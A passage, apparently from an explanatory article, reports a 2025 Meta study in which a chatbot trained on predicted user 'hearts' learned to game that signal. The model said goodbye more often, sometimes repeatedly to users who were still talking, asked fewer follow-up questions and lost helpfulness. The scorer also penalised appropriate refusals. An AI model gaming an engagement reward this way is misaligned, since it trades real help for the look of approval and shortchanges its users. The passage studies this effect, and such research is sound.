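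Meta had a similar experience with its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to predict which messages users would mark with a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot on a combination of this score and rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight on the score, and tested them on real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
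|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | — | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | — | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The model learned to say goodbye, and sometimes said it repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished talking. Both versions of the model trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

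The scorer predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users left them. But hearts are a poor measure of helpfulness. Users leave them on only about one message in a thousand, so even the 28% increase meant just 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. They also rarely leave one when the chatbot refuses a request, so the scorer sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

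They were more successful with length, which they describe as particularly easy for a model to exploit. They made sure beforehand that the scorer's preferences were only weakly related to message length, and average length changed by no more than 2% in either version.
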